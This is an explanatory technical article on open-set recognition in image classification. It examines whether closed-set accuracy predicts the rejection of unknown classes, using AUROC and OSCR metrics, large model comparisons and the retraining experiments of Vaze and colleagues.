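# Closed-set accuracy as a predictor of open-set rejection

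## Rejecting unknown classes and the claim about accuracy

Open-set recognition (OSR) is a computer vision task in which a classifier must label images of the classes in its training set and reject images of any other class. An ordinary image classifier only labels. Its last layer has one output for each training class, and it picks the class with the highest output, so every image receives a training label, however badly it fits. For years researchers treated rejection as a separate problem and built special methods for it. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of a classifier's ability to reject unknown classes comes with accuracy on the known ones.

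A classifier might be trained on photographs of 100 bird species that include Wilson's warbler, a small yellow bird with a black cap, but not the hooded warbler, which is also yellow but has black extending down around its throat. If someone uploads a photograph of a hooded warbler, the right response is "none of these", but the network has no such output and may well return "Wilson's warbler" with high confidence. The 100 species are the known classes. The unknown classes are everything else, including the hooded warbler, every other missing species, and everything that is not a bird. Closed-set accuracy is the share of test images from the known classes that the classifier labels correctly, so it doesn't depend on what the network does with the hooded warbler.

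An old and obvious fix is to add a 101st class for "other", but the number of possible unknown classes is unlimited. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides them into known unknowns, for which a developer can collect some training examples, and unknown unknowns, which appear only in use. A network trained with an "other" class learns to recognise the examples in that class, but it may not reject inputs unlike them.

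### Two kinds of shift

The hooded warbler is a case of semantic shift, in which the class of the subject changes. A pencil sketch of a Wilson's warbler is a case of covariate shift, in which the class stays the same but the image looks different. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes both shifts in terms of the distributions of an image X and its label Y. Covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes the distribution of Y. Semantic shift also changes the distribution of X, because pictures of new things look different. A test of semantic shift therefore always includes some change in appearance, and a method can do well on it by reacting to lighting, resolution or background.

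The two shifts usually call for opposite responses, since most users want the sketch labelled correctly and the hooded warbler rejected. Yang and colleagues give medical imaging as one exception, where a cautious hospital may prefer a system that declines any scan unlike those in its training data.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a neighbouring field, broadly means flagging any input unlike the training data, whether it differs in class, style or quality. In practice, its boundary with OSR is blurry. Yang and colleagues hold that most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift, and that the two fields address the same problem with different conventions. OSR researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. OOD researchers usually treat one dataset as familiar and others as foreign, for example small photographs of animals and vehicles as familiar and photographs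 of house numbers as foreign. OOD methods may also train on collected outliers, which the OSR convention discourages. Vaze and colleagues separated the fields more sharply, reserving the term OSR for semantic novelty.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

To reject images from unknown classes, a detector, or scoring rule, gives each image a score for how likely it is to belong to a known class. The developer picks a threshold. Images that score above it get the classifier's label, and those below it get "unknown".

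Suppose three bird photographs from known species score 9, 7 and 4, and two from unknown species score 5 and 2. No threshold gets all five right. A threshold of 6 rejects both unknown birds but also the known bird that scored 4, and a threshold of 3 accepts all three known birds but also the unknown bird that scored 5.

Counting correct decisions at one threshold is a poor way to compare detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed out that if one group is far larger than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing the larger group. They used AUROC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves. This area is the probability that a random known-class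 image scores higher than a random unknown-class image. The five birds give 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one known and one unknown image. The 9 and the 7 are higher than both unknown scores, while the 4 is higher than the 2 but lower than the 5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all five would not change the AUROC.

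AUROC doesn't measure whether the classifier assigns the right label. If the classifier had given the bird that scored 7 the wrong species name, the AUROC would still be 83%. This is a gap for a system that has to both classify known classes and reject unknown ones, and Dhamija and colleagues filled it with the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which tracks two rates as the threshold falls. The correct classification rate is the share of known-class images that score above the threshold and receive the right label. The false positive rate is the share of unknown-class images that score above the threshold and so receive a known label. Here are both rates for the five birds, with the bird that scored 7 mislabelled.

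| Threshold | Known birds accepted | Correct classification rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

In the last row the threshold accepts everything, so the correct classification rate equals the closed-set accuracy, two in three. OSCR is usually summarised as the area under the curve of the correct classification rate against the false positive rate. Here that area is 50%, because the known bird both has the right label and outscores the unknown one in only three of the six pairs. OSCR therefore rises when a classifier labels more known images correctly, even if its rejection stays the same, so a link between accuracy and OSCR would be partly true by construction. Vaze and colleagues stated their correlation in terms of AUROC, the standard measure in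 OSR research, which does not depend on whether known images are labelled correctly.

### Two scores from a plain classifier

The final layer of a classifier produces one raw number per known class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the known classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline score, and it became the standard one.

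They reported that a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. Yet real digits tended to receive still higher probabilities, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, so the score still ranked images usefully.

The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit before the softmax is applied. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −1, −2). Each logit of the second image is 3 lower than the matching logit of the first, which divides every term in the softmax formula by $e^3$. This factor cancels, so both images get an MSP of 97.6%, and no threshold on MSP can separate them. Their maximum logits are 6 and 3, so a detector that uses MLS with a threshold of 4 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

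Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, base the case for logits on this property, which they call translation invariance. Softmax keeps some information about the size of the logits, since doubling the first image's logits to (12, 4, 2) would push its MSP above 99.9%. But it discards their overall level, which may matter. Dhamija and colleagues had already noticed that unknown images often produce shorter feature vectors (the lists of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits) than known ones, and shorter vectors tend to give smaller logits.

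### What researchers expected before 2021

There were two reasons to doubt that a good classifier would be good at rejection. The first was that training on known classes rewards only the features that tell those classes apart. If bill colour were enough to separate one bird species from the 99 other known species, a network could in principle ignore the rest of the bird, and would then accept an unknown species with the same bill. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) argued more generally in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* that supervised training specialises a network's representations to the known classes, which makes unknown ones hard to distinguish. On this view, a stronger classifier might be worse at rejection because it had overfitted more closely to the known classes.

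Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, described thresholding the softmax output as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the same distinction, stating that "uncertain is not unknown". A blurred photograph of a known warbler may produce low confidence, and an unknown fish may look so much like a hammerhead shark that confidence stays high. Bendale and Boult judged that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce properly uncertain outputs.

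Vaze and colleagues present the overfitting worry as something "one may expect". It was a plausible intuition, but they noted that many papers on new methods did not report closed-set accuracy, so there was little published evidence to check it against. Papers that did mention accuracy tended to treat it as something a rejection method should avoid harming. Yoshihashi and colleagues, for example, advertised unknown detection "without harming the known-class classification accuracy".

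The specialised methods fall into a few families. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax brought extreme-value calibration to neural networks. It measures how far an image's outputs lie from the average for its predicted class, uses a statistical model of the largest such distances in training, and moves some of the score to a new "unknown" output when the distance is extreme. A second approach generates examples of unknown classes. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues used a generative network to make images close to the training set that belong to none of its classes, and trained on those. Reconstruction methods train a network to rebuild its input and treat a poor copy as a sign of an unknown class. *C2AE* (2019) rebuilds each image using a class label, so a known image should come out well only under its own label, and an unknown image should come out poorly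 under every label.

Prototype methods learn a representative point for each known class and reject an image that lies far from all of them. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) reversed this idea by learning a "reciprocal point" that represents everything outside a given class, so an image counts as a member of the class when it lies far from the point. The follow-up, *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021), known as ARPL, added a limit on the space left open to unknown images and a variant, ARPL + CS, that generates confusing training samples. ARPL + CS was one of the two leading methods when Vaze and colleagues reviewed the field. The other, OpenHybrid, fits a model of probability density to the classifier's features and rejects images in low-density regions.

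The published results seemed to settle the case for such methods. The common benchmarks hold back some classes of a familiar dataset as unknown. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the MSP baseline had a reported AUROC of 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. ARPL + CS had 78.2% and OpenHybrid 79.3%. On CIFAR-10, with six of the ten classes known, the baseline reached 67.7% and OpenHybrid 95.0%. There was little to gain only on handwritten digits, where the baseline already reached 97.8%.

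### The 2021 claim

Vaze and colleagues made a claim in three parts. The first is that a classifier's ability to make the "none-of-above" decision is "highly correlated" with its closed-set accuracy, across training objectives and network architectures. This is the opposite of what the overfitting worry would predict. But the correlation comes from comparing different models, so it could arise because something else, such as a better training recipe, improves both accuracy and rejection.

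Vaze and colleagues then retrained the plain baseline with standard techniques for higher accuracy, and claimed that it matches or beats the best specialised methods on several benchmarks. They trained an existing leading method the same way and called the remaining difference marginal. If that holds, much of the gap in the published figures reflected weak training of the baseline. They attribute the result to the maximum logit score in the version quoted so far, but to a baseline that uses the maximum softmax probability in the abstract for their talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

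The remaining part is a new set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which grades unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones. It is meant to measure how well a model detects new classes, separately from how it responds to changes in low-level appearance. They claimed that the difference between the plain classifier and the leading method was negligible on these tests too.

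The paper's full title is stronger than any of this, asking whether a good closed-set classifier "is all you need", though the conference listing drops the question mark. A plain classifier could equal every method of its day and still leave room for a better one, and it could still reject unknown classes rather badly in absolute terms. The paper's conclusion is more guarded than its title. It reports "insufficient evidence to reject" the idea and calls OSR a critical problem that needs further investigation.

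## Accuracy and rejection compared across many trained models

The simplest evidence for the 2021 claim comes from comparing trained models. Researchers plot each model's closed-set accuracy against its AUROC and usually summarise the trend with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. This evidence is easy to gather because hundreds of trained classifiers are free to download, but on its own it cannot rule out a common cause of high accuracy and high AUROC.

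### Three methods on five small benchmarks

Vaze and colleagues first compared three methods, the plain classifier scored by MSP, ARPL, and ARPL + CS, all using the same lightweight convolutional network. They tested them on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with unknown classes from the related CIFAR-100 dataset, and TinyImageNet. For each method and benchmark, they trained on five different choices of known classes and averaged the results. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, and the pattern held when they added the counterfactual-image method of Neal and colleagues.

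The benchmarks in this figure differ far more in difficulty than the methods differ in quality. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. A plot that pools the two datasets will therefore slope upwards even if higher accuracy doesn't improve rejection on either one. The invented example below shows two models on each of three datasets.

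| Dataset | Model | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Digits | B | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| House numbers | A | 96 | 93 |
| House numbers | B | 97 | 92 |
| Small photographs | A | 80 | 76 |
| Small photographs | B | 84 | 75 |

On every dataset, the more accurate model is worse at rejection. Yet the correlation across all six rows is about 0.97, slightly higher than the real 0.95. The average accuracy in the table is 92.7 and the average AUROC is 89.2. Both digit models are well above both averages and both photograph models are far below them. These gaps are much larger than the reversals within each dataset, so they largely determine the correlation.

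The real data allow a partial check, because Vaze and colleagues published the standard deviations across the five choices of known classes. For the plain classifier on TinyImageNet, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.83 points and AUROC only 1.36. The slope of the best-fitting line through the five results is

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{1.36}{4.83}$$

where $r$ is their correlation. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the slope cannot exceed 0.28. A choice of classes on which the classifier was ten points more accurate would come with at most 2.8 extra points of AUROC on that line. Between datasets the trend is much steeper. With the same training settings, the plain classifier had 64.3% accuracy and 68.9% AUROC on TinyImageNet, and both figures are close to 100% on digits, so a line from one dataset to the other has a slope of 0.8 to 0.9. That is about three times the most that TinyImageNet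 alone allows.

The cap is similar for ARPL (0.30) and ARPL + CS (0.35). On the other four benchmarks, the plain classifier's accuracy varied too little between choices of classes for the cap to rule out much.

This doesn't refute the claim, because each choice of classes is a different task, and 20 easily confused classes will lower accuracy even if the classifier is no worse. The calculation suggests that no single line relates accuracy to rejection across tasks. It doesn't test whether a better classifier rejects better on a fixed set of classes, and three methods per benchmark are too few to answer that question.

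### ImageNet models on the same classes

The ImageNet comparison avoids the pooling problem because every model has the same 1,000 known classes and is tested on the same unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues used ready-made classifiers from several architecture families. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The vision transformer (ViT) treats an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer also works on patches but with simpler layers. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 Easy and 1,000 Hard unknown classes based on their distance from the known classes in ImageNet's category tree.

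The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard classes and 0.63 on the Easy ones. A straight-line fit on accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on Hard and about 40% on Easy (the squares of the correlations). Vaze and colleagues found the weaker relationship unsurprising given how much the architectures differ. That may be part of the explanation, but both results come from the same models, so the variety of architectures can't by itself explain why the correlation is so much weaker on Easy.

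The ViT broke the trend on both sets. Vaze and colleagues pointed out that it had benefited from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has thousands of categories beyond the 1,000 known classes. Some of those extra categories were in the Easy and Hard sets, so the network had already trained on some of the classes that the test treated as unknown. The exception is therefore weak evidence against a link between accuracy and rejection, and better evidence that a model's training history can change its AUROC without a matching change in accuracy. The MLP-Mixer models had the same kind of pretraining, though Vaze and colleagues did not describe them as exceptions.

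Within the ResNet family, the correlation rose to 0.99 on Hard and 1.00 on Easy. This partly addresses the objection about mixed architectures, since ResNets share a design and differ mainly in depth. Vaze and colleagues also tested four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns, and found a correlation of 0.97.

These correlations are very high, but they come from very few models. With four points, the standard approximate 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.97 runs from about 0.13 to above 0.99. ImageNet comparisons also have few points, because the original ResNet design comes in only five depths, from 18 to 152 layers. More models of the same kind would narrow the interval, but a deeper ResNet has more parameters, takes more computation and is usually more accurate. If AUROC rises steadily with depth, it will correlate almost perfectly with all three,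 and the plot cannot show which of them matters.

Vaze and colleagues also found that the trend looked less clear at very high accuracies on the small benchmarks. They suggested that either AUROC is also so high there that any pattern is hard to see, or the relationship itself weakens as accuracy saturates. Results from the five easy benchmarks were not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### 525 classifiers and graded difficulty

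Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, ran the comparison on a much larger scale, with 525 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries. Their main score was MSP. They also chose the unknown classes separately for each model, because a test built around one model's weaknesses is a poor way to rank the others. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, consists of images that fooled ResNet-50, and every other model in their collection did better on it than ResNet-50 did.

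They started with the ImageNet-21K classes outside the 1,000 known ones. They removed broader and narrower terms for known classes ("bear", for example, because "brown bear" is known), duplicates, and objects that tend to share a photograph with a known class, such as a pool table with a pool ball. They took 200 images from each remaining class, used the model's average confidence on 150 of them as the class's severity score, and kept the other 50 for testing. A high score means the model is confidently wrong about the class, which makes the class hard to reject.

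They then sorted the classes by score, slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list, and picked the windows at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100. This gave eleven levels for each model, from severity 0 (the unknown classes that the model finds easiest to reject) to severity 10 (the hardest). Most unknown classes appeared at each level for at least one model, so how hard a class is to reject depends heavily on the model. The viceroy butterfly was an exception. It looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class, and all 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

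Giving each model its own test makes models harder to compare, because two models at severity 5 face different classes. Galil and colleagues argued that the comparison is still fair at severity 10. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's hardest. A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own hardest, so A also beats B on B's hardest classes. The reverse argument works for severity 0, but no similar argument covers the levels between. The argument is also approximate, because the levels are based on average confidence, and a higher average does not guarantee a lower AUROC.

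Galil and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC averaged over all severity levels. This correlation compares only how the two measures rank the models. At levels 0 to 8 it was between 0.60 and 0.73, higher than for any other factor they examined, including the number of parameters and the input image size. At levels 9 and 10, accuracy no longer predicted AUROC. Level 10 is one of the two levels at which the comparison between models is soundest, but every model performs close to chance there, which leaves little difference between models to predict.

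Among the 20% most accurate models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. A drop of this size would be expected even if the link were equally strong at every level of accuracy, because these models differ little in accuracy and other factors therefore explain more of the variation in rejection. If accuracy and AUROC followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, keeping only the top fifth by accuracy would cut the correlation to about 0.37, which is inside the range that Galil and colleagues observed. Their result therefore does not show that the link weakens at high accuracy. Whatever the cause of the drop, accuracy is a weak guide to which of two leading models rejects better.

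Galil and colleagues also calculated each model's in-distribution ranking, which is the probability that a correct answer on a known-class image gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Across all 525 models, its correlation with rejection was 0.4 to 0.5, lower than for accuracy. Among the top fifth, it did better than accuracy, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.77, and at severity 10 it was the best predictor of all. So among models of similar accuracy, a better clue to rejection is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

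Models that reject easy unknown classes well do not always reject hard ones well. The correlation between model rankings at severity 0 and severity 10 was only 0.38. Rankings barely changed between neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, with correlations above 0.95, and Galil and colleagues concluded that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model.

### Distillation, vision transformers and CLIP

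Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and training except for one technique. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of another network, improved rejection the most at most severity levels above 3. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more at severity 3 and below. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made no useful difference. These matched pairs are much better evidence than a scatter plot of unrelated models, but they did not hold accuracy constant, so a distilled model may reject better because it is also more accurate.

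A subset of ViTs performed best, even among models of similar size. One of them, ViT-L/32-384, ranked first at every severity level. Other ViTs with different training recipes did not stand out, even when trained on a similar amount of data. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful recipes had in common.

One possible explanation is that the pretraining data overlaps with the unknown classes. Those classes came from ImageNet-21K, and several of the successful recipes use ImageNet-21K for pretraining, as in the exception Vaze and colleagues found. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because one recipe on the list comes from a paper whose title refers to good results "without pre-training".

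CLIP is further from the usual pattern. It learns to match images with text, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, without being trained on those classes specifically. Its confidence score is the highest similarity between the image and any class name. The best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models, but its advantage shrank as severity rose, and at severity 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues suspected that the class names were responsible, since "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are similar as text regardless of how the insects look.

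CLIP was also worse than other models at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. When Galil and colleagues added softmax, or a classification layer trained on the known classes, this ranking improved a great deal, but rejection became mediocre. This runs against the general trend across the 525 models, where better ranking went with better rejection. CLIP is an awkward test case, however, because it was trained on a huge range of captioned pictures, which probably included many of the "unknown" classes.

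### Model size and pretraining data

Model size could also explain the trend, since larger networks tend to be more accurate and could reject better for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Across the whole collection, Galil and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and AUROC at severity 5, clearly lower than the correlations for accuracy.

Within families, however, the correlation between model size and rejection varied widely. It was 0.94 for Swin transformers, 0.91 for ViTs and 0.79 for ResNets, but −0.85 for Res2Net, −0.94 for Twins and −1.0 for NesT, where larger models were worse at rejection. Some of these families contain only a few models, and Galil and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from most of the samples for single architectures. The same warning applies to the near-perfect ResNet result of 2021, which shows that the trend holds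 when the architecture is kept roughly constant, but not that it is typically as strong in other families.

Pretraining data is a more serious confounder because it can affect AUROC in two ways. A network pretrained on many categories may learn more varied features, which would improve its ability to detect anything new. But if the pretraining set contains the classes that the test treats as unknown, the test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar things. Accuracy usually rises somewhat in both cases, so the two effects look the same on a plot of accuracy against AUROC.

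*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research. In its experiments, pretraining generally improved detection of the images least like the known classes, but some of these images came from ImageNet. The pretrained networks had not seen those exact pictures but had learned from others of the same classes, which may have inflated the scores. Larger or newer architectures did not always detect better. One suggested reason is that most detectors were designed and tuned for ResNets.

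### Larger comparisons since 2025

The closest replication of the ImageNet comparison is by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 models, covering nine architecture types and six pretraining setups. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD (new classes from ImageNet-21K) and Textures (photographs of surfaces). For models with low to medium accuracy, the relationship was close to linear. On ImageNet-OOD, the points scattered above about 75% accuracy, and the choice of pretraining data mattered more.

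The scatter can be traced to pretraining data. The best ViT and ConvNeXt models (ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design) were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the unknown classes. Their AUROC jumped while their accuracy hardly changed. This is the same exception seen with ViT in 2021, now in a larger group of models. It is another reason, besides the narrower range, why accuracy predicts less among the most accurate models, which are the most likely to have had extra data.

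Li and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers are fundamentally the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so they had little reason to favor the 2021 claim. They still concluded that higher ImageNet accuracy generally goes with better detection. Their models came from the same two public libraries that Galil and colleagues used, so the study tests the claim on different unknown images but not on models from a new source.

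Their results also show that the trend can be of little practical use. They reported FPR@95, the share of unknown images that a classifier accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. With MSP on ImageNet-OOD, it was 83% for ResNet-18, 81% for ResNet-34 and 77% for ResNet-50. This order fits the 2021 ResNet result, since the deeper networks are more accurate, but even ResNet-50 accepted more than three quarters of the unknown images. The order was the same on Textures. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of living things, ResNet-34 was slightly worse than ResNet-18.

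The trend is less certain for detectors that do not rely on the classifier's outputs. Some of these use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the typical features of each known class, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared such detectors across modern pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the known data. Accuracy was "not a reliable proxy" for detection, and even an advantage of more than ten points in accuracy often brought no improvement. Some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with no further training on the known classes, matched or beat their fully trained counterparts at detection. The correlations from 2021 and 2023 mostly concern scores computed from the classifier's outputs, so they should not be generalized to every detector.

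*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) isolates the effect of pretraining more clearly. It tested 30 classifiers, with 5.3 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, and scored each by its best FPR@95 across 21 detectors. In all seven matched pairs, the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a lower FPR@95 than the one trained only on the 1,000 known classes, by 4.7 points on average. For models that began with CLIP pretraining, an extra stage of training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet lowered FPR@95 by 3.4 points but changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Even the best combination of model and detector accepted 64.4% of the unknown images.

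A gain in rejection with almost no gain in accuracy is hard to explain if accuracy drives rejection. The extra classes may have made the features richer or included some of the test objects, but neither explanation depends on better classification of the known classes. For models trained on the known classes alone, the clearest test is to keep one architecture and change only the training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) did this with 56 versions of ResNet-50 in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, and found that rejection improved with accuracy up to a point, then declined.

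## Retraining the plain classifier and its specialised rivals

Vaze and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind in 2021. They kept the lightweight network that earlier OSR papers had used, improved its training in stages, and then trained two specialised methods with the improved training. If accuracy on the known classes drives rejection, AUROC should rise in step with accuracy, and giving the plain classifier equally good training should remove most of the specialised methods' lead. The lead did mostly disappear, but AUROC did not rise in step with accuracy.

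### Where the 57.7% baseline came from

The specialised methods had earned their reputation through comparisons with a very weak baseline. Almost every paper quoted the same AUROC of 57.7% for MSP on TinyImageNet, which came from the 2018 experiments of Neal and colleagues. According to the public code, all the models in those experiments trained for only 30 epochs (passes through the training images). OpenHybrid, whose reported AUROC was 21.6 points higher, trained for 10,000 epochs.

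With 100 epochs and the training settings of the ARPL paper, the plain network reached an AUROC of 68.9% with MSP. The change in training is the likelier cause of this 11-point gain. A different choice of known classes could explain some of it, but AUROC had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points across the five choices that Vaze and colleagues used. Nearly half of the baseline's eventual improvement on TinyImageNet probably came from training it about as long as its rivals, before anyone tried to make it more accurate than usual.

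### From 69.6% to 84.0% on TinyImageNet

The network has nine convolutional layers and represents each image with 128 numbers. The table shows its results from the 100-epoch starting point to the best result. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it, except that RandAugment replaces CutOut. All figures are percentages averaged over the five choices of known classes, and the last column is each row's gain in AUROC divided by its gain in accuracy.

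| Row | Change | Epochs | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | AUROC gain per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point, scored by MSP | 100 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 51.4 | |
| 2 | Same network, scored by MLS | 100 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 50.7 | |
| 3 | Longer training, cosine schedule | 200 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 64.3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | CutOut | 200 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 64.7 | |
| 5 | RandAugment | 200 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 67.3 | 0.55 |
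| 6 | Longer training, two restarts | 600 | 82.5 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 0.59 |
| 7 | Warmup | 600 | 82.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | |
| 8 | Label smoothing | 600 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 2.71 |
| 9 | Ensemble of five networks | 600 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 | 0.91 |

Several of these changes concern the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the network's weights. The starting recipe cuts it abruptly at fixed points. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly, a restart returns it to its starting value, and warmup raises it gradually from zero over the first 20 epochs. To keep the network from memorising the training images, CutOut blanks out a square in an image and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions.

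Vaze and colleagues describe the step from row 7 to row 8 as longer training in their main text, but their appendix lists 600 epochs for both rows and attributes the gain in accuracy to warmup and label smoothing together. The order of the settings in the appendix suggests that warmup was added first, as in the table above. If so, label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. Whichever came first, the two techniques together raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.8.

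Accuracy alone cannot explain both this step and the earlier ones. The move to 200 epochs with a cosine schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by only 5.2. Each point of accuracy at the label-smoothing step came with about seven times as much AUROC as that. A straight line fitted to rows 2 to 7 is

$$\text{AUROC} = 75.5 + 0.47 \times (\text{accuracy} - 77.4)$$

and all six rows lie within 0.9 points of it. At the 84.2% accuracy of row 8, the line predicts an AUROC of 78.7%. The actual figure is 83.0%, which is 4.3 points higher. The correlation over the whole sequence is still 0.93, as Vaze and colleagues report, because both measures rise almost throughout. A high correlation of this kind is compatible with a large contribution from something other than accuracy.

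Label smoothing is a plausible source of such a contribution because it changes what the network learns to output. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100% for the right class and zero for the rest. With smoothing strength $s$ and $K$ known classes, the usual target for the right class is

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{K}$$

and the target for each other class is $s/K$. A common strength is 0.1, which with 20 classes gives targets of 90.5% and 0.5%. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues used 0.9, which gives 14.5% and 4.5%. This is very heavy smoothing, and a network trained towards such flat targets will produce logits of a quite different size and spread. Those are the quantities from which MSP and MLS compute their scores, so rejection can change even for images that the network labelled correctly all along.

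The technique was also specific to TinyImageNet. The best smoothing strength on every other small dataset was zero, so the improved recipe there consisted of longer training, a better schedule and stronger augmentation. Vaze and colleagues chose the strength of the smoothing and the augmentation by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training images, which came only from known classes. Rejection improved even though they did not tune either setting for it, which favours the 2021 claim.

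The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because each row comes from one training run per choice of classes. For example, CutOut raised AUROC by 0.6 points while accuracy fell by 0.1, and warmup raised AUROC by 0.2 with no change in accuracy. Some rows also combine several changes, such as the number of epochs and the schedule. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary improvements in training also improve rejection, but weaker evidence that they do so by raising accuracy, since every training change affects more than accuracy.

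Switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC by 0.7 points but lowered OSCR by 0.7. According to Vaze and colleagues, this is probably because softmax removes the effect of feature length, which helps to separate correctly labelled images from the rest. At the next step, OSCR rose by 13.6 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy, as expected since OSCR incorporates accuracy.

### The same training for specialised methods

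Vaze and colleagues then applied the improved recipe, without the ensemble, to all six standard benchmarks. They also retrained ARPL + CS and OSRCI, the counterfactual-image method of Neal and colleagues. Like CIFAR-10, the benchmarks of handwritten digits and house numbers have six known classes and four unknown ones. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC, with the mean of the six benchmarks in the last column.

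| Method | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *As published* | | | | | | | |
| MSP | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| OSRCI | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OpenHybrid | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| ARPL + CS | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
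| *Retrained* | | | | | | | |
| OSRCI | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| ARPL + CS | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| MSP | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| MLS | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |

The plain classifier with MLS gained 15.6 points on average over the published baseline. About 13.9 of these came from better training, and the other 1.7 from using logits instead of probabilities. The gain from logits ranged from 0.3 points on TinyImageNet to 3.5 on CIFAR-10.

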